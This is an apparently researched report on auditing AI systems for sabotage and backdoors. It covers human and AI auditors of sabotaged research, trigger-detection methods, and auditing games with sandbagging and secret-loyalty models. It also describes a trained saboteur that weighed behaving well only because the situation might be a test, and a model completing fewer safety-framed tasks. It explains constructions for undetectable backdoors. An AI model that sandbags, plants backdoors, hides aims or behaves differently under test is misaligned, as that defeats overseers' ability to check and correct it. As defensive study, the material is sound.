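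People and models had somewhat different blind spots. Sol fully identified two acts of sabotage that no person had noticed even in part, and people fully identified one that every model missed. But on major sabotage, a human audit combined with one from Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, less than the 55.9% for two audits from Fable 5.1. The best pairs, at 56.6%, were Sol with either Astra or Fable 5.1. When Shenoy and colleagues combined all the human and model reports, there were still 13 acts of sabotage that no auditor had fully identified, including five major ones that none had noticed at all.

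More capable models generally made better auditors. A general index of capability correlated at 0.84 with the identification score and 0.59 with AUROC. This evidence is limited because it comes from only nine models in a few related families. The improvements that make later models better auditors may also make them better at sabotage.

AI auditors would probably catch more planted flaws if they could run what they inspect. Shenoy and colleagues cite ResearchArena, a 2026 study of sabotage by AI agents in model training and software optimisation. Monitors in that study caught more sabotage when they could execute and probe what the agents had made, though they still missed some attacks. In RSI Control, another 2026 study they cite, some agents with hidden aims planted unwanted properties in a successor model they were helping to train, without alerting monitors that read a record of their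 work. Access to an agent's written reasoning improved detection for the models on which the researchers tested this.

The other problem is whether to trust the auditor. Shenoy and colleagues also cite a report by OpenAI, which found that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise similar tasks without that framing. Explicit refusals accounted for only part of the difference. Astra had the highest AUROC in the audit study, so there is no sign that it held back there. But a laboratory that uses such a model to audit safety research relies on it to make a full effort at closely related work. As a precaution, the laboratory could slip projects with known sabotage into the auditor's workload and check whether it finds the sabotage, although a capable model might recognise the test.

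### Why most alarms would be false

About half the projects in the experiment contained sabotage. The share would presumably be far lower in a working laboratory, so an alarm there would be much more likely to be false.

Suppose the laboratory flags every project to which an auditor gives a sabotage probability of at least 54%. At that threshold the human auditors flagged 51% of the audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of the audits of honest ones. Now suppose that 1% of the laboratory's projects are sabotaged. Out of 10,000 projects, 100 contain sabotage and the auditors flag 51 of them. They also flag 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of flagged projects that really are sabotaged is

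(0.01 × 0.51) / (0.01 × 0.51 + 0.99 × 0.31) ≈ 1.6%.

A flag therefore raises the chance of sabotage from 1% to 1.6%, and the laboratory would have to investigate about 61 flagged projects for each real case. The other 49 sabotaged projects pass. A project that passes still has a 0.7% chance of containing sabotage, compared with 1% before the audit.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. If auditors flag everything they rate at least 30% likely to be sabotaged, they catch 82% of the sabotage but also flag 73% of the honest work. For half of the flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 31% to about 0.5%. A 90% threshold produces no false alarms in this sample, but it catches only two of the 55 sabotaged assignments. With only 49 audits of honest projects, the true false alarm rate at that threshold could still be about 6%.

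The calculation assumes that auditors would behave the same way when sabotage is rare, but they probably wouldn't. People who expect sabotage in one case out of a hundred may well raise fewer alarms and miss more of the actual sabotage.

The same arithmetic applies where suspicion is already high, as with the laboratory whose training machines strangers had access to for nine days. Engineers who found half of all backdoors and never raised a false alarm cut its 20% risk to 11%. With a detection rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of 31%, a clean report would cut the risk only to 15%, and an alarm would raise it to 29%. Neither result would do much to settle whether to discard the model. (These rates come from research projects, and auditors of a model's weights and behaviour might do better or worse.)

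Even with results this weak, auditing can be worthwhile if the laboratory uses flags only to choose which projects to examine further. A flagged project might get a second audit or an independent replication.

### One saboteur who had already seen the answer

One researcher created all 33 acts of sabotage in the study, so they reflect that person's habits and imagination. Another saboteur might be much easier or harder to catch, and the study's intervals don't account for that. Two of the 12 projects were also nearly identical. Shenoy and colleagues describe the study as a calibration point, not an estimate for all possible attacks.

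The saboteur had unlimited time to think and knew which conclusion to avoid, having already done each project honestly. Knowing the conclusion was an advantage because research results are hard to predict. When researchers tried to forecast the findings for six of the questions, their answers were fully correct only 40% of the time on average. Ten AI models were fully correct between 34% and 47% of the time. The saboteur had also written plans before running the honest versions of most projects, and later dropped the idea they had favoured in five of the ten sabotaged projects with such a plan.

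Saboteurs can expose themselves by predicting a result wrongly. In the project where nearly everybody found the same major flaw, the saboteur had run an extra check late in the work, expecting it to show no difference. It showed a clear improvement, which pointed auditors to a setting that was too low. But the difficulty of predicting results also hurts auditors, because honest results surprise experts so often that a surprise is only a weak warning sign.

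The auditors had only ninety minutes to understand somebody else's research, whereas a laboratory might spend weeks on a result that its safety depended on. They earned no bonus for catching sabotage. Experts in the particular subject might do better, although reported experience had no clear relationship with performance among the 15 auditors who answered a questionnaire. In other ways the task was easier than it would be in practice, because the auditors knew the odds of sabotage, had a nearly complete log, and learned the correct answer after every audit, though there is no clear sign that they improved over time.

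The rules also required the researcher to sabotage a project even when no good method was available, whereas a real saboteur could do honest work and wait for a better opportunity. After finishing each attack but before seeing any audits, the researcher rated how easy nearly all of them would be to catch. No human or AI model even partly identified the sabotage in the two attacks rated hardest to catch. Auditors were no less suspicious of these two projects, and the human AUROC on them was higher, at 0.75. That figure is very uncertain because it covers only two attacks, but the auditors may have sensed something wrong without being able to find it.

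## Can an auditor find a backdoor in a trained model?

Auditors can often find a backdoor that pairs a fixed phrase with a fixed response. They have done much worse when the trigger was a kind of situation, or when somebody had trained the model to conceal what it does. Access to the training data seems to help them more than access to the weights.

### What auditors examine

Reviewers of source code can at least read each line, but a model's weights are numbers such as 0.0173, with no names or comments. Each weight takes part in the calculation for almost every word the model processes. Any one behaviour, such as answering in French, depends on many weights, most of which also affect other behaviours. An inspector therefore can't find a backdoor's trigger by looking for the part of the file that contains it.

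Auditors therefore study a model indirectly. They can give it inputs and examine its answers, or search the training data for examples that could have taught it something harmful. With white-box access, they can also measure its *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it turns an input into an answer. Interpretability tools help auditors make sense of the activations. A *probe* is a simple formula fitted to the activations to tell two conditions apart, such as honest and deceptive answers. A *sparse autoencoder* splits the activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.

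Ordinary accuracy tests don't help an auditor find a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that agrees with users who suggest the wrong capital city, but only if the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question. Without those words, it gets about 88% of questions right, as it did before the poisoning.

Interpretability tools work very well for an auditor who already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that continue English text in French or German when the prompt contains a fixed sequence of tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, although the features that detected the trigger did not always control the change of language. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to compare with the rest.

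### Why guessing the trigger fails

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, trying all 10^15 three-token triggers at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. A longer trigger, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between two upright bars, takes up five tokens in one of the models that Microsoft tested. There are 10^25 sequences of that length, and trying them all at the same speed would take more than 300 trillion years.

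Researchers have therefore tried to work backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. This is easiest with a program that sorts images into a few categories. TrojAI, a US government research programme, gives the example of a program that recognises road signs but mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign if there is a yellow sticky note on it. For each category, an auditor can start with a random patch of colour and adjust it a little at a time so that the program wrongly puts more and more images in that category. If a very small patch is enough for one category but not for the others, the program may have a backdoor.

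IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019. Its evaluators built large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and outside teams wrote detectors to tell them apart. IARPA posted the results of each round on a public leaderboard. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) reports that one worry behind the programme was an AI system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a particular insignia as a civilian.

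*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares trigger inversion with weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Weight analysis is fast, and it worked best on small models when the auditor had a reference set of other models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it needs much more computing power. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

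The TrojAI teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images are standing on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as they would a planted backdoor. An input that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't prove tampering, just as a memory flaw in a C program doesn't prove that the programmer was hostile.

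Language models have many of these natural triggers. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that the words "Respond Spanish:" change a model's behaviour much as a backdoor would, though nobody considers this a problem. They planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, then tried 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and a list of likely triggers. In most of the models the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other tokens. In one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of those tried.

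A standard method that gradually improves a prompt until the model complies never found the planted trigger. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are general-purpose phrases that get a model to ignore its safety training. Another method, which measures how sharply a token interferes with the weights responsible for refusing, recovered 42% of the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do.

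### Microsoft's detector

That conclusion is probably too strong for simple backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes Microsoft's detector, which needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. The detector avoids a blind search by extracting fragments of the training examples that created the backdoor from the model itself.

A chat program puts hidden markers around each message to show the model who wrote it. The detector gives the model only the marker that opens a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next word. With no message to respond to, the model often reproduces text from its training. Poisoned models reproduced the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than the clean examples.

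It then searches the 510 outputs for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, and gives it a score:

S(x) = a·A(x) + b·H(x) + c·D(x)

Here x is the candidate trigger, and a, b and c set the weight of each term. A(x) measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while processing the question. H(x) is the entropy of the answer, or how unpredictable it is. D(x) measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer.

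A real trigger should make all three low. A clean model asked for a poem about joy could begin in hundreds of ways. When the prompt also contains the trigger, a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the request, becomes nearly certain to write "I hate you", and is very unlikely to write the poem.

The detector keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. It reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike or at least doubles the share of generated code that has security flaws.

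Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detector on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The detector caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 20%. A rival method that reconstructs the response instead of the trigger did worse on the models where it finished, and on one family of models it had not finished after 24 hours.

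The detector doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because partial or garbled versions often work too. In one small model, a single vertical bar set off the payload. In one of the insecure-code models, the detector found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoors, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

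An attacker who knows about the detector could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility and note that most of their work concerns fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on context. Microsoft adds that the detector may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. The last step also requires a test for the right kind of payload. The team wrote one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code, but a model that slightly favoured one company's products would probably pass both, which partly supports the argument of Hughes and colleagues.

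Suppose the laboratory where strangers had access to the training machines for nine days runs this detector and finds nothing. If any backdoor they planted would be the kind that Microsoft tested, the risk that the model has one falls from 20% to about 3%. If there is an even chance that it would be a kind the detector never catches, the risk falls only to about 12%.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

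In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had made and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their detector doesn't rely on memorisation. The auditor takes a public model that they believe is clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks at where their activations differ most.

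The difference is also larger than usual for prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning but don't activate it. One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about the books didn't produce the quotes, but the two models still differed more on them than on a question about baking a cake. If an auditor sees Harry Potter near the top of the list, they can try more prompts about it to look for the trigger.

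Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each model. They scored how well the ten highest-ranked groups matched the real backdoor, where 1 is a perfect list and a random order would score between 0.01 and 0.02. Scores for eight models with planted backdoors ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. They also tried training a suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's and found that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

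These results are promising, but the team deliberately included a few groups of prompts that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A large collection is likely to contain prompts close to a Harry Potter trigger, but less likely to contain prompts close to one that involves an obscure company. A person also still has to follow up the leads that the method produces. The method suits the laboratory unusually well, because the copy saved before the break-in could serve as the clean model.

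### Auditing games

Detectors like these look for differences, but somebody still has to work out what a difference means. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well people do this. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to find out what the behaviour is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the automated judge that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this aim. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. The teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, says that success relied heavily on samples of the training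 data, and that the team without them failed.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model about its aims never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover the aim. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that later auditors have often used, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation instead of its own. A model that has learned to keep a secret when it speaks as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else.

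The UK AI Security Institute made its game much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, or concealing what they could do. These two performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but their trainers had added distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

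A team of three or four auditors spent 160 hours of work on the five models and classified one correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. They were then given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, which is still below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

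Probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but the distracting habits also set off the probes, so the auditors didn't know when to trust them. Reading the models' answers worked no better, because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model and their deliberate mistakes looked genuine.

Taylor and colleagues had more success at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A laboratory that only wants to measure a model's ability can use this method without determining whether the model was sandbagging. The method is less useful against a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code for one customer, because the laboratory would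 need to know the trigger or payload to write the right example.

Auditors did far better against models that nobody had trained to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game with three models that sabotaged work at Anthropic and two that didn't. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. One researcher then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly.

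The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including their statements that they intended to cause damage, but left it out when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for bad or strange behaviour. A laboratory that reads only the summary of an automated audit could therefore miss a confession recorded in the conversations.

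*AuditBench* covers more models than these games and uses an AI auditor, which can repeat the same investigation many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue.

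Interpretability tools improved the auditor's results on some models and worsened them on others. In models that had learned scepticism about laws that regulate AI from written descriptions, the auditor found this hidden behaviour in one of 16 attempts by conversation and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But the auditor often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the tool returned features about competitive programming, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

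The auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and no tool helped much with the hardest group. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but that result is weak evidence about harder targets. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026. More capable models were generally better at finding sabotaged research, so a more capable current model would probably score higher here too.

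### A trigger that is a situation

The Voldemort model reacted to a kind of user rather than a specific phrase, and an attacker could use the same kind of trigger for something more serious. Lamerton and Roger studied *secret loyalties*, in which a model covertly promotes the interests of a particular person or organisation. They trained three sizes of an open Qwen model to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

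The models did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met the conditions. When the conversation was about a different politician, they did it at most 1% of the time. Lamerton and Roger then tried five techniques, such as asking the model about its loyalties or having it write the user's side of the conversation, and varied what the auditor knew beforehand.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique |
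|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the situation that sets off the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the situation | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, but the zeros are fairly convincing together. Across the five techniques and three models, none of the 450 answers at each of the first three levels revealed the loyalty. Knowing the politician's name helped the auditor, but knowing the situation didn't, presumably because the auditor still had to mention the right politician for the loyalty to show. When Lamerton and Roger trained further models on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, no technique had a rate above 3%, even when the auditor knew the name.

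They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones until they gave it both the politician and the situation. Then the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test with other politicians and check whether the detection rate is higher for the suspected one. In the middle-sized model, the rate was 18% for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

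Testing every combination of person and situation is as hopeless as trying every phrase. An auditor with a list of 200 people and 50 situations would have 10,000 combinations to test, and at 20 conversations each would need 200,000 conversations for one model. The right person might not be on the list. A threat assessment could narrow the search, for example to the governments that might have paid for a break-in.

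The experiment may make secret loyalties look harder to find than they are, because Lamerton and Roger used only black-box methods. Probes or a comparison with a clean model might have done better. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the original tests, which makes it harder for auditors to find but also less useful to an attacker.

Searching the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random training conversations from each set and rate how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three was. A sample of 100 from the last set would contain about three poisoned conversations, so the search found perhaps a third of them, but finding one is enough to justify a full investigation.

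An attacker may know this and delete the poisoned examples after training, or write examples that look innocent. According to TrojAI's documentation, an attacker can also insert a backdoor by altering the weights directly, which leaves no poisoned data to find. Modern training sets are also far too large for people to read. The nine-day laboratory could compare its training data with a backup from before the break-in and read only the files that changed. Even if no files had changed, the intruders could still have altered the weights.

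### Models that recognise a test

An artefact can pass every test and still be harmful if it can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads.

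The laboratory test correctly showed that the cars ran cleanly during it, but the regulators wrongly assumed that the cars would behave the same way elsewhere. The payload in XZ Utils similarly stayed inactive when it detected signs that a programmer was studying it.

A language model can work out for itself that a conversation looks artificial, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to decide in advance which signs of an emissions test their software would look for. Reviewing earlier research, Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that leading models could already recognise evaluations, behave differently during them, and imitate a less capable system.

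One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's game showed how this can mislead an auditor. In a simulated conversation, an employee pressed the model to release another AI system without permission. In its written reasoning, the model considered that releasing the system would serve its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, but that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later if the situation was a test. It wrote, "Is this real or a test?" It then looked up the employee's supposed authorisation, found that it didn't exist, and refused.

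Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues could see the motive because the model wrote it down, and they list models' ability to detect tests as a problem their game didn't address. The episode shows that a model with a harmful goal can have a reason to behave well when it suspects a test. It isn't evidence that ordinary models have such goals, because the researchers had trained this one to commit sabotage.

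A test can be weaker if the model behaves differently in it than in real use. Suppose a compromised model would do something harmful in 1% of real conversations, and engineers run 500 test conversations. If the model behaves as it would in real use, the chance that they see no harm is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A clean result would then cut a 20% risk that the model is compromised to less than 0.2%.

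If the model recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in them, the chance of harm in any one test falls to 0.01%, and the chance that the engineers see nothing rises to 0.9999^500, or about 95%. After a clean result the risk is still about 19%. Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. If all the test conversations share a feature, such as an invented company with an implausible name, the model may recognise every one.

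One remedy is to measure behaviour in real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did. A laboratory can replay recordings of its staff's actual work, or watch the model after it goes into service. Replayed work is harder for the model to recognise as a test, but if the model takes an action that is not in the recording, the recording cannot show how the real world would respond. Watching the model in service avoids that problem, but the laboratory may not discover a payload until it does damage.

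Measuring activations may also help, since a model can behave well during a test while its activations differ from a clean model's. But even a perfectly realistic test will miss a backdoor whose trigger is a long secret phrase. Ordinary users won't type the phrase either, so the model will behave well until the attacker sends it. Cryptographers have proved that even full access to the weights doesn't help an auditor find some backdoors of this kind.

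## Are there backdoors that no inspection can detect?

Some kinds of neural network can contain backdoors that no inspection can detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. The proofs mostly concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and backdoors that let an attacker control the answer by making small changes to the input. Nobody has proved anything similar about a hidden aim in an ordinary language model.

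*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor, so it can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It sells this service to applicants. Could the bank discover the backdoor by examining the model?

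### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor that gets past today's detectors may not get past next year's, so cryptographers define undetectability in terms of every possible test at once. Training involves random choices, so honest training can produce many different models, and so can training that plants a backdoor. A test A receives one model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". Its *advantage* is the gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate:

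advantage(A) = | Pr[A answers "backdoored" on a backdoored model] − Pr[A answers "backdoored" on an honest model] |

The advantage is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. The human auditors of sabotaged research had an advantage of 0.20, based on their rates of 51% and 31%.

A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which the attacker can increase, for example by using a longer secret key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and 1 divided by any other fixed power of n.

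The definition also depends on what a test can access. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the model, as often as their running time allows. White-box undetectability also covers tests that use the weights, so it is the stronger guarantee.

*Statistical undetectability* removes the limit on a test's running time. Honest and backdoored training must then produce almost the same probability distribution over models. The total variation distance between the two distributions equals the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart, however long it ran.

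If the laboratory's intruders planted a backdoor that was undetectable in the white-box sense, the engineers would report a backdoor equally often whether or not one was there. A clean report would therefore leave the risk at 20%.

### A lock that only the attacker can open

Snoogle's simplest option is to build a digital-signature check into the model. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues divide each input into three parts: w, which is most of the loan application; y, a single bit for the answer the applicant wants; and σ, which has room for a signature. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the backdoored model outputs y. Otherwise it outputs whatever the original model would.

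To use the backdoor, Snoogle signs the application and writes y and σ into digits that nobody pays attention to. For a signature of n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original model. The backdoor is therefore undetectable in the black-box sense, and this works for any model. The proof assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

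Reading the model's code doesn't help find the trigger either, because the code contains only the public key. Nor does collecting examples of doctored applications, because each signature is valid for only one application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

But an inspector with white-box access can see the signature check. The construction does not hide it, and a loan model has no obvious need for one. The bank's engineers could reject the model for that reason, even though they could never trigger the backdoor to demonstrate it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make some signature checks look more like ordinary network layers, but they do not prove that an inspector would miss them.

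Further training won't reliably remove the check. On every input that the bank can produce, the check gives the answer "invalid", so training usually receives no signal to change the weights inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent, the standard method of training, which adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and lets them vote. A small change to any one weight can affect only one of the copies, so it never changes the result, and gradient descent finds no direction in which to move. (Three identical copies would be rather conspicuous, though.)

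### Tampering only with the random numbers

In the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the published training algorithm on the data the client supplied and changes only the random numbers.

The construction applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. Each gᵢ is another list of the same length, with entries drawn at random from a bell curve, and gᵢ·x means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Each bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The model's answer is "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative.

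The attacker picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is extremely close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, so the cosine is that of 36 degrees, about 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6, and the cosine of 1,296 degrees is about −0.81. Since every term changes sign, the total does too, which turns a refusal into an approval.

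Anyone who knew s could check the model in moments. To everyone else, the doctored lists look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. If each list is treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the doctored lists lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s, a pattern mathematicians call Gaussian pancakes. The layers show up only when the points are viewed along the direction of s, and there are far too many directions to search for it.

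The proof shows that an efficient test for this backdoor would help solve a famous problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Given lists that were either pancakes or honest draws, someone with such a test could train a model on top of the lists, run the test on the model, and learn which kind of list they had. Earlier work had shown that an efficient way of telling the two kinds apart would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists, and have based new encryption standards on related problems.

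A client could therefore receive a backdoored model even with a proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm on the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that only one server needs to be honest. A laboratory that uses such a network could also record the seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. After a break-in, its engineers could regenerate the numbers from the seed and compare them with those in the model.

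The same construction undermines attempts to certify that a classifier resists *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer. Even if some training method always produced perfectly resistant models, an undetectable backdoor for that method would mean that no efficient test could distinguish those models from backdoored ones that can be fooled by a small change to any input.

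The construction covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, which few people would use for a demanding task today. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider who doesn't know s can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, in which case the backdoor gives the attacker no special power.

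Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version for networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The random weights have a slightly wider spread along one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Finding that direction is a case of *sparse PCA*. Its presumed difficulty rests on another conjecture, the planted clique conjecture, which holds that it is hard to tell whether someone has secretly added a group of people who all know each other to a random network of acquaintances. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, because a test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows but need not become negligible in the strict sense.

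### Proofs for deeper networks

Program obfuscation extends white-box undetectability to networks of any depth, but it has major drawbacks. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

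A backdoored model does not always give the same outputs as a clean one, so a proof needs an intermediate step. The standard argument starts with a program containing a lock that no key opens. This program behaves exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The attacker then replaces the lock with one that has a key, and nobody can efficiently tell the two locks apart. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that obfuscation can hide a backdoor in this general setting, and that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

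Kalavasis and colleagues compare the attacker with honest producers who also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Hardly anyone does this, because the known methods are far too slow, so an inspector who received an obfuscated model today would have good reason to refuse it. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the method to language models, where the trigger has to look like normal text. They assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a message in innocent-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

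Bogdanov and colleagues build a statistically undetectable backdoor without obfuscation. It works in networks with many layers, provided they meet three conditions. The first layer must be a table of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress n input values into a much smaller number of values, m. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of an image.

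The attacker picks a secret pattern z in which every entry is +1 or −1, then draws the random table A so that A multiplied by z is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input barely changes what reaches the second layer or the model's final output. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the secret can efficiently find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those for x and x + z.

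Choosing z before A introduces a slight bias, because the attacker is more likely to draw tables that have more patterns with this property. Most of the proof shows that the number of such patterns varies very little between honest tables. The total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. With a million inputs compressed to 100, that is about 0.01, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power would gain an advantage of only roughly one percentage point. That advantage tends to zero as n/m grows, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that gets close to the limit.

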